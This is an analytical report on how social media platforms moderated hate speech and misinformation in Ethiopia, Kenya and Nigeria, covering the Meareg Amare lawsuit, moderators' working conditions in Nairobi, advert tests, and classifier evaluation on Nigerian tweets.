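Meareg Amare, an ethnic Tigrayan, was a professor of chemistry at Bahir Dar University, in the capital of the Amhara region. In October 2021, Facebook posts accused him of links to the TPLF. *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’* (Goldberg, 2026), which draws on an interview with his son, Abrham Meareg, reports that the posts falsely described him as a supporter and funder of Tigrayan militants and gave his university department and home address. Commenters called him a snake. Some complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged others to act quickly. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead outside his house.

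Abrham had asked Facebook to take the posts down. Foxglove's *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop* says that the company ignored his requests and that its algorithm promoted the posts. Foxglove supports the resulting lawsuit, so this is one side's account. The posts gave a real person's name and address next to an accusation of treason in wartime, and a relative of that person had reported them. An Amharic reader could have seen the risk without deep knowledge of proverbs or slang, and the posts were not the kind that defeat a classifier. The same month, Ndegwa and Smith announced that Meta had temporarily begun removing claims that individuals were spies, traitors or informants. They did not say when the rule took effect, so it may have come too late for Meareg.

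Better moderation might have saved Meareg's life. The argument for that is stronger than in Myanmar, where an army did most of the killing, because the posts singled out one man and told readers where to find him, and Facebook had three weeks to act. But no court has yet examined whether the killers had read the posts, and people who wanted to attack him could have learned where he lived in other ways. He was a well-known Tigrayan in an Amhara city at the height of the war, and the day before his death Abiy had declared a state of emergency and called on citizens to take up arms.

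### The case in Nairobi

On 14 December 2022 Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya's High Court. His co-petitioners are Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian at Amnesty International who says that false accusations on Facebook have made it unsafe for him to go home, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan civil society group. They want an apology and about $2.4 billion for funds to compensate victims of hate on Facebook. Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* lists further demands, including enough moderators for East and Southern Africa and changes to the algorithm, starting with the emergency steps Facebook took in the United States after the January 2021 Capitol riot.

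The petitioners chose Kenya because a contractor called Sama was moderating Facebook posts from Ethiopia at a centre in Nairobi. Sama stopped this work in March 2023. Meta asked the court to throw the case out. The High Court of Kenya's *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025) records Meta's arguments that it is an American company with no employees in Kenya, that the events took place in Ethiopia, and that the Kenyan constitution does not apply there. Meta also argued that the case was really a contract dispute, because everyone who joins Facebook accepts terms of service that send disputes to courts in California.

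Justice Mugambi rejected these arguments on 3 April 2025. The judge held that the High Court could hear the petition because it concerned possible violations of constitutional rights, and that these might have resulted from what moderators in Kenya did or failed to do, even if the effects were felt elsewhere. The judge also referred the case to the Chief Justice, who is to appoint a bench of at least three judges. That bench will have to consider how far platforms are responsible when their AI contributes to rights violations, and whether Meta's algorithms deliberately treat some regions worse than others.

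The ruling allowed the case to go ahead but made no finding that Facebook had contributed to Meareg's death. The petitioners have still got further than the Rohingya refugees whose claim in the United States failed under Section 230. After the ruling, Meta asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International USA. The petitioners have since applied to add new evidence, and the court set a hearing on Meta's objections for 12 November 2026. By that date the case was almost four years old and had not reached a trial on the facts.

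In allAfrica's *The Algorithm Increases Harmful Content's Reach*, a lawyer for one of the petitioners explains that Kenyan law applies because the moderation decisions originated in Kenya. This reasoning could give companies a bad incentive. If local moderators expose a platform to local courts, the platform can reduce its legal risk by employing moderators elsewhere or using only software. The judge relied mainly on the moderators, although the petitioners had offered other grounds that would avoid this problem, such as Meta's sale of advertising to Kenyans and the posts' visibility to users in Kenya.

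### When moderation serves a government

The Ethiopian government was a party to the war, so every decision about which posts to remove could help or hurt it. Crisis Group gives the example of Meta's list of dangerous organisations, which are banned from having a presence on Facebook. Human rights groups have credibly accused the TPLF, the Amhara militias known as Fano and the Oromo Liberation Army of atrocities against civilians, including widespread sexual violence. Of the three, Meta banned only the Oromo Liberation Army, a rebel group fighting the government. It also left the federal and Eritrean governments on the platform, though both had been implicated in abuses. Crisis Group allows that the ban may have been right but says nobody outside the company can tell how Meta decided.

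In June 2021 Meta acted against the government's interests by removing a network of fake accounts that criticised opposition politicians in Amharic. But lax enforcement could also help the authorities. After the journalist Lucy Kassa reported on a 13-year-old girl with burns from a possible incendiary weapon, a pro-government account with more than 200,000 followers posted Kassa's photo and called for her arrest, in a conflict during which Ethiopia had detained dozens of journalists. VICE reported that the post was still up months later, with more than 6,000 likes.

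Ethiopia's 2020 hate speech law has had no noticeable effect on incitement, in Crisis Group's judgement, and may discourage legitimate dissent. If a platform removed whatever officials called illegal under such a law, its removal figures would rise, and the increase would look like better moderation.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research to describe how the government and its supporters used Twitter during the war to portray the TPLF as a threat to the country's existence and Western criticism as neo-colonial. Many who spread these messages were ordinary supporters, including Ethiopians abroad. The authorities once relied mainly on censorship, internet shutdowns and direct repression, but have since added what researchers call a "media army", along with paid influencers and coordinated messages, and have borrowed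 the language of fact-checking. More recently, state-aligned campaigners have used AI-made images and videos.

Content moderation is poorly suited to stopping this kind of campaign. Most of the messages contain no slur or threat, and a real person who repeats the government's line breaks no rule. The same organised supporters can also report their opponents' posts in large numbers, as Chala's interviewees described rival groups doing. Responding to reports faster without checking them properly would give those supporters more power.

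A shutdown makes moderation even more one-sided. People in Tigray cut off by the blackout could not report a post that endangered them, appeal against a removal or publish their own account of events, while their opponents elsewhere could still do all three. A platform that uses the number of reports to judge where harm is occurring would have found little sign of it in Tigray.

Rules against false rumours are the hardest to apply fairly in these conditions. Ndegwa and Smith wrote that Meta, advised by more than 50 local partners and independent experts, was removing persistent false claims about who had committed violence in Ethiopia, how severe it was and who the victims were. In DAIR's sample, one post used the hashtag "#FakeAxumMassacre" to deny a massacre that survivors had described and that Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Associated Press had corroborated. A reviewer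 could identify the denial as false once those investigations existed, but until then the survivors' posts were unverified accusations of atrocities, much like the Raya Kobo post that the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove. A strict rule against unverifiable claims could have silenced the survivors first, and the government could have kept them silenced for longer by keeping journalists out.

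## Kenya: a moderation centre in Nairobi and the 2022 election

Facebook posts that Ethiopians reported during the Tigray war went largely to an office in Nairobi, where the contractor Sama had moderated Facebook for all of sub-Saharan Africa since 2019. *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (Perrigo, 2022) draws on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees and on hundreds of pages of payslips, contracts and emails. In early 2022, nearly 200 people worked in the office, and together they spoke at least 11 African languages. That is an average of about 18 people per language to cover both days and nights.

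Sama is based in California and describes itself as an "ethical AI" company. *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, reports that moderation made up only 4% of Sama's business. The rest was labelling data to train software. Sama advertised across Africa for speakers of particular languages who would move to Kenya. Some applicants answered adverts for "call center agents". Daniel Motaung, a South African graduate, answered an advert for Zulu speakers and learned what the job involved only after arriving in Nairobi and signing a non-disclosure agreement.

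### Fifty seconds per post

Kenyan moderators took home about $1.46 an hour. Those from other countries took home about $2.20 because Sama paid them a relocation bonus. Sama said its moderators earned three times the Kenyan minimum wage. Three MIT researchers reported a roughly consistent figure in a 2021 study, which put average pay at the company, including benefits, at about 2.5 times the minimum. But moderators compared themselves with people doing the same work for Facebook elsewhere, who earned far more. Low pay also made it harder to keep moderators with scarce language skills. Six Ethiopians resigned in one week in January 2022, while their country was still at war.

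Sama's usual target was 50 seconds per item, though managers could lower it to 36 or raise it to 70 depending on the workload. At 50 seconds per item, a moderator would review 576 items in an eight-hour day. Moderators' decisions also had to match those of a more senior quality analyst at least 84% of the time. A moderator who only just met both targets would make about 90 decisions a day that an analyst would have called wrong.

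In 2018 Facebook said publicly that reviewers did not have to review a set number of posts. A Meta spokesperson told Perrigo that the company asks contractors to let moderators take as much time as they need. Meta may have asked for this, since the moderators said the pressure to work quickly came from Sama's managers. But those managers justified the pressure by saying that "the client" had noticed slow times.

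One of Facebook's rules was probably worse for languages with weak software. Facebook told moderators to approve a video after watching the first 15 seconds if the title, transcript, thumbnail and top comments looked innocent and neither users nor software had flagged a specific moment. A decent transcript and a working classifier can make this fairly safe in English, but moderators had much less reason to trust either in Amharic. Perrigo found a two-hour Facebook Live video in which a man speaking Amharic called anyone married to a Tigrayan or an Oromo a traitor. The Ethiopian group Network Against Hate Speech said in March 2021 that it had reported this video and more than 70 others. The video stayed up for at least three more months. The 15-second rule could explain that, although nobody outside the company knows how much of it the reviewer watched.

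Moderators also had to watch murders, rapes, suicides and child sexual abuse. Sama employed counsellors, but one of them told Perrigo that managers regularly refused requests to give moderators a break. Facebook let moderators blur videos or turn them black and white, but one moderator said he left these options off because he might miss something and lose marks.

### The lawsuits

In July 2019 Motaung organised more than 100 colleagues, who demanded double pay and threatened to strike. Sama suspended him and fired him that August. Sama's letter accused him of bullying and coercing colleagues and of putting the relationship with Facebook "at great risk". Motaung was drafting papers to register a union at the time. He denies the bullying, and Sama denies that any strike or labour action took place. On 10 May 2022 Motaung sued Meta and Sama in Nairobi, alleging forced labour, human trafficking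 and union-busting, as Perrigo (2022) reported in *Meta Accused Of Human Trafficking and Union-Busting in Kenya*.

Sama announced in January 2023 that it would stop doing content moderation, and more than 180 moderators lost their jobs. Its chief executive later said she regretted taking on the work. The moderators sued Sama and Meta that year over what they called an unconstitutional layoff. They also sued a second contractor, Majorel, because it had taken over the work without hiring them. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could be sued in the country over the layoffs. Like the later ruling in the Meareg case, this ruling settled only whether the case could proceed.

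In December 2024 the moderators' lawyers filed medical reports with the labour court. The Guardian reported that Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had diagnosed more than 140 of the moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The people assessed had volunteered and were suing for damages, and some came from countries at war, so the diagnoses alone do not prove that the job caused the illness. Still, 140 is about three quarters of everyone in the case, even if every moderator Kanyanya did not assess was healthy, so the selection of people for assessment cannot explain the high share. Facebook had reason to know about the risk, because in 2020 it agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators over similar complaints.

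The dispute has since grown. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* describes a suit by 30 former moderators against Meta and Sama's Kenyan company. Each wants 120 million shillings, more than 160 years' pay at the gross salary Sama paid foreign staff in 2022, so the claim is plainly for lasting injury and not lost wages. In November 2026, more than four years after Motaung sued, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) still treated the question of who is accountable for the harm as open.

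Gathimba argues that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs and has effectively taken Meta's side. The jobs are real, but a client can easily take them away. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after losing another Meta contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The contract was presumably for data labelling, since Sama had left moderation three years earlier.

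### Where the work went

Majorel, a Luxembourg company later bought by the French outsourcing firm Teleperformance, moderated for Meta in Nairobi only briefly. Elswah's interviewees believed that Meta had then moved the work to Ghana, though Meta had not confirmed this. In April 2025 The Guardian and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on a centre in Accra where Majorel employed Meta's moderators. Workers there described depression, insomnia and drug use, and lawyers were preparing new cases. Teleperformance disputed the allegations. Moving the work does not seem to have solved the problem that led moderators in Kenya to sue.

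TikTok kept its moderation in Nairobi. It hired Majorel in 2023 to cover sub-Saharan Africa, and the contract was still running when Elswah's study came out in December 2024. One moderator told Elswah of a daily goal of 1,000 items, which in an eight-hour day leaves about 29 seconds for each, much less than at Sama. Moderators had one hour a day for lunch, using the toilet and recovering from what they had seen.

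In 2023 Kenyan moderators formed the African Content Moderators Union, which had more than 150 members. Their complaints also matter to users, because a moderator who is exhausted or afraid to ask for help is more likely to guess, and classifiers then learn from those guesses, as Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) point out in *Content Moderation in the Global South*.

### Adverts in two languages

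Kenya benefited little from having the continent's moderation centre in its capital. The country was due to vote on 9 August 2022, and ethnic violence after the disputed 2007 election had killed more than 1,000 people. Weeks before the vote, Global Witness and Foxglove repeated the advert test they had run in Ethiopia, submitting ten adverts in each of Kenya's official languages, Swahili and English. They took the wording from real hate messages, according to Nation's *How undercover probe caught Facebook napping on Kenya elections*. The adverts called for rape, slaughter and beheading, and some compared people to donkeys and goats.

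Facebook approved 17 of them straight away. It rejected three English adverts for bad grammar and profanity, then approved them after Global Witness corrected the grammar and removed the swear words, according to Nation's *Facebook operations risk being suspended over hate speech*. The corrected adverts still contained the calls for violence. As before, none of the adverts ran.

| | Swahili | English |
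|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 10 | 10 |
| Approved at once | 10 | 7 |
| Approved after edits to grammar and profanity | 0 | 3 |
| Rejected for hate speech | 0 | 0 |

The Ethiopian test did not show whether Facebook would have caught the same content in English. In Kenya, Facebook approved calls for beheading in English, the language its software handles best, which a shortage of Swahili training data cannot explain. Perhaps the advert checks were poor at detecting hate speech in any language, or perhaps the software had learned from American examples and did not recognise Kenyan ethnic groups as targets. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. All three rejected adverts were in English, but this is only weak evidence that the checks worked better in English, because three rejections falling at random among the 20 adverts would all be in English about one time in ten.

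Meta replied that it had dedicated teams of Swahili speakers and software to find harmful content, and otherwise repeated its defence from Ethiopia. On 20 July it added that, in the six months to the end of April 2022, it had acted on more than 37,000 pieces of content in Kenya for hate speech and more than 42,000 for violence and incitement. Like Meta's figures for Ethiopia, these totals leave out whatever Facebook missed. ARTICLE 19's *Kenya country report* (2022) had already criticised the lack of country-level data before the vote. After Meta released these figures, Global Witness resubmitted two of the adverts, one in each language, and Facebook approved both (WHYY, *In a 3rd test, Facebook still fails to block hate speech*).

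The authorities responded inconsistently to hate speech, and demanded more of Facebook than of the politicians whose speeches supplied much of it. The National Cohesion and Integration Commission, which Kenya set up after the 2007 violence to reduce ethnic tension, gave Facebook seven days to deal with hate speech or face suspension. Ministers refused to shut the platform down, according to African Business' *Kenya* (2022). They were probably right, since a ban would also have cut people off from news about the vote, but their refusal meant the commission could not carry out its threat. A senior interior ministry official had also said that Kenya would not prosecute politicians for hate speech until after the election, to avoid "wasting resources".

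Publicity seems to have worked better. According to Foxglove's *We helped reduce hate speech on Facebook in the Kenyan election* (2022), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the pressure had helped Meta's teams improve the AI systems they used alongside reviewers. It is odd that a company with a large safety budget needed a campaign group to run a test of 20 adverts. Foxglove counts the outcome as a partial victory but concedes that nobody outside Meta knows how much hate speech got through.

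### TikTok and the days after the vote

TikTok had attracted much less scrutiny than Facebook, though it was the most downloaded app in Kenya. For the Mozilla Foundation study *From Dance App to Political Mercenary*, Madung (2022) searched TikTok for the names of candidates, parties, places and ethnic groups. The search turned up 132 videos from 33 accounts that appeared to break TikTok's rules or came close. Together, the videos had more than 4 million views. One clip of the presidential candidate William Ruto, viewed more than 445,000 times, had a caption claiming that he hated Kikuyus, Kenya's largest ethnic group, and wanted revenge. Another video, made to look like a detergent advert, said that Ruto's party could remove "madoadoa", or stains. It named four ethnic groups as examples and showed pictures of past election violence.

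A Kenyan would immediately understand the detergent video, but a classifier looking for slurs would find little in it. Former TikTok moderators told Madung that they often reviewed videos from countries they did not know. One of them, Gadear Ayed, had to judge videos in Hebrew without being able to read the language, and checked 1,000 videos a day, sometimes at two or three times normal speed. Ayed's experience matches what moderators in Nairobi later told Elswah, though it is not direct evidence about Kenya.

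Madung searched for bad videos, so the study cannot show how common they were. The evidence that TikTok's algorithm promoted them is indirect. Many had far more views than their accounts had followers, but this also happens with harmless videos on TikTok. Still, TikTok took down several of the videos after seeing the research, which suggests that it agreed with Madung about at least those. Its head of public policy in Africa told Context, a Thomson Reuters Foundation news service, that the company had a dedicated team for the Kenyan election and worked with accredited fact-checkers.

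The hardest period came after polling day, when both Ruto and his rival, Raila Odinga, claimed victory. The electoral commission had published more than 46,000 result documents so that anyone could check the count, and people with very different motives did their own tallies. Facebook, TikTok and Twitter had promised to label false claims, but posts falsely claiming that police had kidnapped a member of Ruto's alliance went viral on Facebook and Twitter without a label and were still up in November, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2022). Facebook also ran paid political adverts in the two days before the vote, when Kenya bans campaigning. It could have switched these off without anyone reading Swahili, because it knew the date and which adverts were political.

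Kenya avoided violence on the scale of 2007 in the 2022 election, but this doesn't vindicate the platforms. Nor can they be blamed for the earlier violence, since few Kenyans used Facebook then.

### Moderating Swahili

Kiswahili (Swahili) has more than 100 million speakers by Elswah's count and is one of the few African languages with paid human reviewers, so it should be one of the easier languages to moderate. Elswah surveyed 143 frequent social media users in Kenya and Tanzania and interviewed 23 moderators, content creators and digital rights advocates. The survey was not a random sample, so its percentages are only a rough guide.

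Swahili varies a great deal between countries. "Shoga" can mean "friend" in Tanzania but usually means "gay" in Kenya, so a moderator from the wrong country might remove a greeting or overlook an insult. Contractors in Nairobi hired almost only Kenyans, partly to avoid the trouble of getting visas for other East Africans. When Kenyan moderators did not understand a Tanzanian post, they asked the quality analyst, who was usually Kenyan as well and might tell them to make a decision and discuss it later. If the guess was wrong, they lost marks. Hiring almost only Kenyans also makes accuracy scores like Sama's less reliable, because a moderator and an analyst who misread a Tanzanian post in the same way would count as agreeing.

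Young people in Nairobi speak Sheng, a fast-changing variety of Swahili that borrows from English and other Kenyan languages. New words come from songs, memes and political events, and usage differs from one neighbourhood to the next. Many speakers also mix Swahili and English within a sentence. Ten East African language researchers told Elswah that this makes it hard to collect training data, and that they struggled to find people who could label Sheng. Some relied on students and friends, and others used ChatGPT, which is risky because a classifier trained on its labels would learn to repeat its mistakes in Sheng.

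Companies dealt with these differences in three ways:

| Platform | Rules | Who reviews Swahili posts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mostly the same worldwide | Mainly Kenyans, who also reviewed English posts from places such as Norway and the United States |
| TikTok | Some vary by country | Mainly Kenyans, who review only East African posts |
| JamiiForums | Follow each country's norms and context | People from the country where the post was written |

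TikTok, for example, allowed Kenyans to post about khat, a stimulant leaf that is a legal cash crop there, but removed such videos from Tanzania. This approach accounts for local differences, but moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they sometimes forgot which rule applied where. Local rules can also protect local prejudices, for instance when a platform removes posts about gay rights because most people in a country disapprove.

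The digital rights advocates whom Elswah interviewed thought JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion site, did best at moderation. It uses software only to remove spam and insults and to hide posts that many users have reported. A person then decides whether to restore the hidden posts. A member of its team said that knowing the local context also helped it resist governments, because staff could tell why officials wanted a post removed. The site has about three million users a day. Larger companies could reasonably say that they can't rely on people this much for every post, but they could still hire some Tanzanian moderators.

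About 70% of the people surveyed had reported a post at least once, and 46% of those said the platform had acted. Some users worked around the reporting system by asking friends to report the same account all at once, or by going to civil society groups with contacts at the companies. A Tanzanian content creator repeatedly reported a Facebook account that was impersonating a relative. After a month with no result, she emailed someone she knew at Meta, and the account was gone in under two hours. The case was evidently not hard to judge, but it had not reached anyone who would review it properly until she used a personal contact, which most users do not have.

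Only 22% of Swahili speakers said that a platform had removed or restricted their posts, compared with 58% of Tamil speakers and about 42% of Quechua and North African Arabic speakers in the same project. This may be why Elswah and colleagues list no disguised Swahili spellings like those that Tamil and Arabic speakers used to get past filters. Fewer removals could mean either that moderators made fewer mistakes in Swahili or that platforms checked it less. More than three quarters of the Swahili speakers worried about hate speech and misinformation, which fits the second explanation better, though people everywhere worry about these.

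### Before the 2027 election

Kenya votes again on 10 August 2027. The biggest changes to moderation since 2022, none of them specific to the election, are that Meta has moved its moderators out of Nairobi, raised the confidence its software needs before removing a post, and begun replacing older systems with newer AI that covers many more languages. The newer AI may well handle Sheng better than a 2022 classifier did. But the higher threshold makes the software less likely to remove harmful posts, and its confidence is likely to be low for a coded video like the detergent advert.

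In 2022, Kenyan fact-checkers relied on contributors who followed claims in local languages. The Standard's *How Kenya's election misinformation spreads faster than facts* argues that platforms and donors need to pay for such networks between elections, not just assemble them during one. Platforms need to pay for reviewers between elections too. Moderators in Elswah and colleagues' study typically got two weeks of training, with examples taken largely from Western celebrities' pages. A company that starts hiring in July 2027 will therefore have reviewers who know its rules but haven't had time to learn how Tanzanians or teenagers in Nairobi talk.

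## Nigeria: moderation in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Pidgin

Nigeria has more than 150 million internet users, almost three times the population of Kenya, according to *Meeting of Nigerian Regulators on Information Integrity* (Alor and Eweje, 2026). Outsiders know less about who reviews Nigerians' posts than about the office in Nairobi. Hausa is the main language of the north, Yoruba of the south-west and Igbo of the south-east. People across the country also speak Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole.

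### Who reviewed posts in 2023

Shortly before Nigeria's general election on 25 February 2023, Ikenze (2023), a policy head at Meta, wrote in *How Meta is Preparing for Nigeria's 2023 General Elections* that the company had more than 15,000 reviewers worldwide, covering over 70 languages including Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa. Ikenze did not say how many reviewers worked in each language, and no public count seems to exist for any of them.

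The claim about Igbo is hard to reconcile with the case of the two beaten men. A user posted the video of them ten months after the election, when Meta had Igbo speakers only for escalated cases. Perhaps Ikenze was counting those specialists, or perhaps Meta dropped its ordinary Igbo reviewers after the vote. If she was counting the specialists, Igbo's place on Meta's list did not help most people who reported an Igbo post during the election, because only escalated cases went to someone who could read the language.

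Ikenze did not list Pidgin as a language Meta reviewed, although the company paid for radio dramas and adverts in Pidgin to warn Nigerians about false news. Meta may have treated Pidgin as English. Meta's four fact-checking partners, AFP, Africa Check, Dubawa and Reuters, rated posts in English, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, and Meta labelled the false ones and showed them to fewer people. A small team could cover Pidgin too. According to the Reuters Institute, Cable Check, a newspaper project with eight full-time journalists, translated its fact-checks into Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Pidgin.

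Some of Meta's other measures worked the same way in every language. For example, WhatsApp users could send an already forwarded message to only one group at a time, down from five. TikTok's *Staying committed to election integrity ahead of the Nigerian General election* (2023) announced an in-app guide made with the Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC), but did not include reviewer numbers or name any languages.

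There is also little evidence of what platforms missed. mySociety's *Countering information disorder in Nigerian elections* reports that hate speech and false news marked the campaign, and that the Centre for Democracy and Development, a research group, set up a "war room" to track them. This is evidence that the material circulated, but not of how platforms handled it. There appears to be no Nigerian equivalent of Global Witness's advert tests, and no well-documented case of a platform ignoring warnings about ethnic or religious incitement, as Facebook did with the posts about Meareg Amare. This may only be because fewer people looked.

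### A random sample of Nigerian tweets

Unlike Ethiopia and Kenya, Nigeria has an estimate of how common hate speech was on Twitter. For *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), researchers started with Twitter users whose profiles gave a location in Nigeria, added any other Nigerian users that those users mentioned, and repeated this until no new ones turned up. They collected 2.2 billion tweets from 2.8 million users, posted between March 2007 and July 2023.

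The researchers drew 30,000 tweets at random from this collection. Four Nigerians, one each from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups, labelled them, and three of the four read each tweet. They labelled a tweet hateful if it attacked people for a trait such as ethnicity, religion or gender, and offensive if it was a personal insult. Only 49 tweets (0.16%) were hateful, and another 1.6% were offensive.

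All three annotators agreed on 90% of tweets, far more often than DAIR's experts did on posts from the Tigray war. But most random tweets are plainly harmless, which makes agreement easy, and the annotators followed detailed written definitions.

A sample with 49 hateful tweets is too small to train a classifier, so Tonneau and colleagues built a separate training set. They started with 1,607 tweets containing words associated with hate or names of groups that Nigerians often attack. They trained a model on these, used it to score millions of other tweets, labelled 100 of those it rated most likely to be hateful, and trained it again. Twenty-five rounds of this added 2,405 tweets, most of which contained none of the original keywords.

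### Why earlier tests looked so good

Researchers usually test hate speech classifiers on posts in which hate is common, because labelling random posts mostly wastes money. Tonneau and colleagues compared classifiers' scores on their random sample with scores on a curated test of 1,965 tweets that various models had rated as likely to be hateful. Half of those tweets were hateful.

The measure was average precision. The classifier ranks all tweets from most to least likely to be hateful. For each hateful tweet, the measure takes the share of tweets ranked at or above it that are hateful, and averages those shares. A perfect ranking scores 100%, while a random ranking scores about the share of hateful tweets in the test, which is 50% for the curated set and 0.16% for the random sample.

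| Model, as tested by early 2024 | Labelled data used to adapt it | Curated test | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaijaXLM-T, further trained on Nigerian tweets | NaijaHate | 89.3% | 33.7% |
| GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model | None | 60.3% | 3.1% |
| Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector | Not public | 60.2% | 4.3% |
| XLM-T, trained on tweets in many languages | American posts | 51.8% | 0.6% |

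The classifier trained on American posts scored 84.2% on a test drawn from the same American data, but performed close to chance on the curated Nigerian test. For example, it wrongly flagged a Hausa phrase meaning "How are you" because the phrase contains a word spelled like an English slur for Jews.

Much of the gap between the last two columns arises because hateful tweets are far rarer among ordinary tweets than in test sets. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a test of 1,000 tweets, 310 of them hateful, it flags 248 hateful tweets and about 7 harmless ones, so its precision is 97%. Among 100,000 ordinary Nigerian tweets, about 160 are hateful. With the same error rates, the classifier catches 128 of those but also flags nearly 1,000 harmless tweets, so its precision falls to about 11%.

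The other reason is that keyword searches find an unusual kind of hate, so a classifier tested on tweets collected this way is tested mostly on the hate that is easiest to find. Only 7.5% of hateful tweets in the keyword-based part of the training set contained none of the chosen words, compared with 94% (46 of 49) in the random sample.

The scores show what models could do in early 2024, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date. A newer model may well rank tweets much better, but it still has to find the one or two tweets in a thousand that are hateful. A developer who reports only a score on a curated test hasn't shown that the model can do this.

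### Checking only the highest-scored posts

No setting of the best classifier gave both precision and recall above 50%, and its highest F1 was 39.5%, so it is too inaccurate to delete tweets automatically. Tonneau and colleagues therefore asked how much hate speech human moderators would catch if they read only the tweets that the classifier ranked highest.

| Share of tweets reviewed | Tweets per day | Hateful tweets caught |
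|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 9,200 | 60% |
| Top 10% | 92,000 | 76% |

Nigerians posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023, of which roughly 1,500 would have been hateful. If reviewers read the top 1%, about one in ten of those tweets would be hateful. Extending the review to the top 10% would mean reading about 350 more tweets for each additional hateful one, so most of the benefit comes from the top 1%.

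At Sama's usual pace of 50 seconds per item, 16 people could read 9,200 tweets in a day. The study paid its annotators $12 an hour, more than five times what Sama's foreign moderators took home. At that rate, wages for the 16 would come to about $560,000 a year, before the cost of managers, counsellors and holiday cover. That is a small sum for a global platform, though Facebook or TikTok would have many more posts to check in Nigeria.

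The sample contains only 49 hateful tweets, so the true figure for the top 1% could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. The study also provides little evidence about Hausa or Yoruba, which each made up 1% of the collected tweets, compared with 77% for English and 7% for Pidgin. A random sample of 30,000 would include about 300 tweets in Hausa, and at the average rate of hate speech, fewer than one would be hateful. *NaijaHate* is very good evidence about Nigerian English but weak evidence about Pidgin, and it can't show whether a classifier works in Hausa.

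It also does not show how much hate speech Twitter removed, because the researchers could collect only what was still online, as all 49 tweets were. Nobody outside the company knows how many others were removed.

### The Twitter ban and the Code of Practice

In its best-known intervention, the government banned Twitter until January 2022 for deleting a tweet by President Muhammadu Buhari. The tweet, which Twitter removed in June 2021, contained provocative remarks about separatists who want an independent Biafra in the mostly Igbo south-east.

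Five months after the ban ended, the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) published a draft Code of Practice for online platforms. *NITDA Draft Code of Practice for Internet Platforms* (2022), a summary by the law firm Templars, explains that the draft required platforms to keep a channel open at all times for government agencies to complain about content. The draft covered both "unlawful" content, which breaks an existing law, and "harmful" content. It defined the latter as content that is lawful but harmful, which hardly limits what an official can complain about.

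NITDA issued the Code later in 2022. It requires platforms to remove unlawful content within 24 hours, according to Sani Suleiman's *Analysis of the Enforcement of Nigeria's Code of Practice* (2025), written for the digital-rights group Paradigm Initiative. Platforms with more than a million users must also file annual reports, as Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Technology Development Agency issued report on compliance with laws* describes. Large platforms must incorporate in Nigeria and appoint a liaison officer.

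ITPulse gives these totals from the reports for 2024:

| Reported for 2024 | Total |
|---|---|
| Complaints registered | 754,629 |
| Pieces of content taken down | 58,909,112 |
| Pieces restored after users appealed | 420,439 |
| Accounts closed | 13,597,057 |

Channels TV's *Google, TikTok, Microsoft Deactivate 13.5m Nigerian Accounts, Remove 58.9m Contents* reports the same number of closed accounts, which it took from a NITDA press statement. But Mondaq's *Nigeria Issues 2024 Online Trust and Safety Compliance Report* gives 28,106,057, citing the agency's full report. The numbers differ by exactly 14,509,000, so one of them probably leaves out a rounded figure from one company. Such a large discrepancy in a headline number suggests that nobody checked the totals closely.

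The total for removals combines hate speech with child abuse material, misinformation and other violations. Restored content is 0.7% of that total, but this is not an error rate because many people whose posts are removed never appeal. The figures also leave out two of the platforms that matter most for politics. Abayomi-Olukunle (2025), in *Online Platforms In Nigeria*, reports that Meta did not use NITDA's template and that X filed nothing. X was included in the previous year's assessment, according to Balogun Harold's *Content Moderation Compliance Report by the NITDA*.

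None of these published totals is broken down by language. TikTok's own figures aren't either, so they don't show whether any of the removed videos were in a language other than English. Arise News' *TikTok Removed 4 Million Videos, Shut Down 86,000 Live Sessions in Nigeria* puts removals in the last quarter of 2025 at nearly twice the 2.1 million of the third quarter of 2024. The Citizen's *TikTok tightens safety measures, deepens Africa partnerships* adds that TikTok removed 99.9% of such videos proactively.

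### Does legal pressure build capacity or censorship?

By regulating platforms, Nigeria has gained some data and a direct line to the companies. Several companies now file figures they might never have published otherwise. At the regulators' conference that Alor and Eweje recorded, an official from NITDA credited its election monitoring room with addressing more than 500 misinformation incidents over previous elections. The agency can also contact the major platforms directly, although he admitted that they may take hours or longer to respond. A small market with no such law would probably wait longer for a response.

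Evidence that the Code has produced moderation capacity is much harder to find. The Code sets a deadline for removing posts, which a company can meet with crude software and no Hausa speakers. Under the reporting rules, companies count removals, which, as in Ethiopia, can rise without moderation improving. X stopped filing reports. Abayomi-Olukunle warns that non-compliance may lead to sanctions but mentions none that NITDA has imposed.

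The evidence for political censorship is stronger, though it is mostly about the powers officials hold. The Twitter ban is the one clear case of officials using such power, and it protected a president's post from a platform's rules. Suleiman points out that no independent body reviews the government's requests under the Code. NITDA's report also does not separate posts that platforms removed on their own from those they removed after the agency intervened or a court ordered it, so its totals would not show whether officials had used the Code against the opposition.

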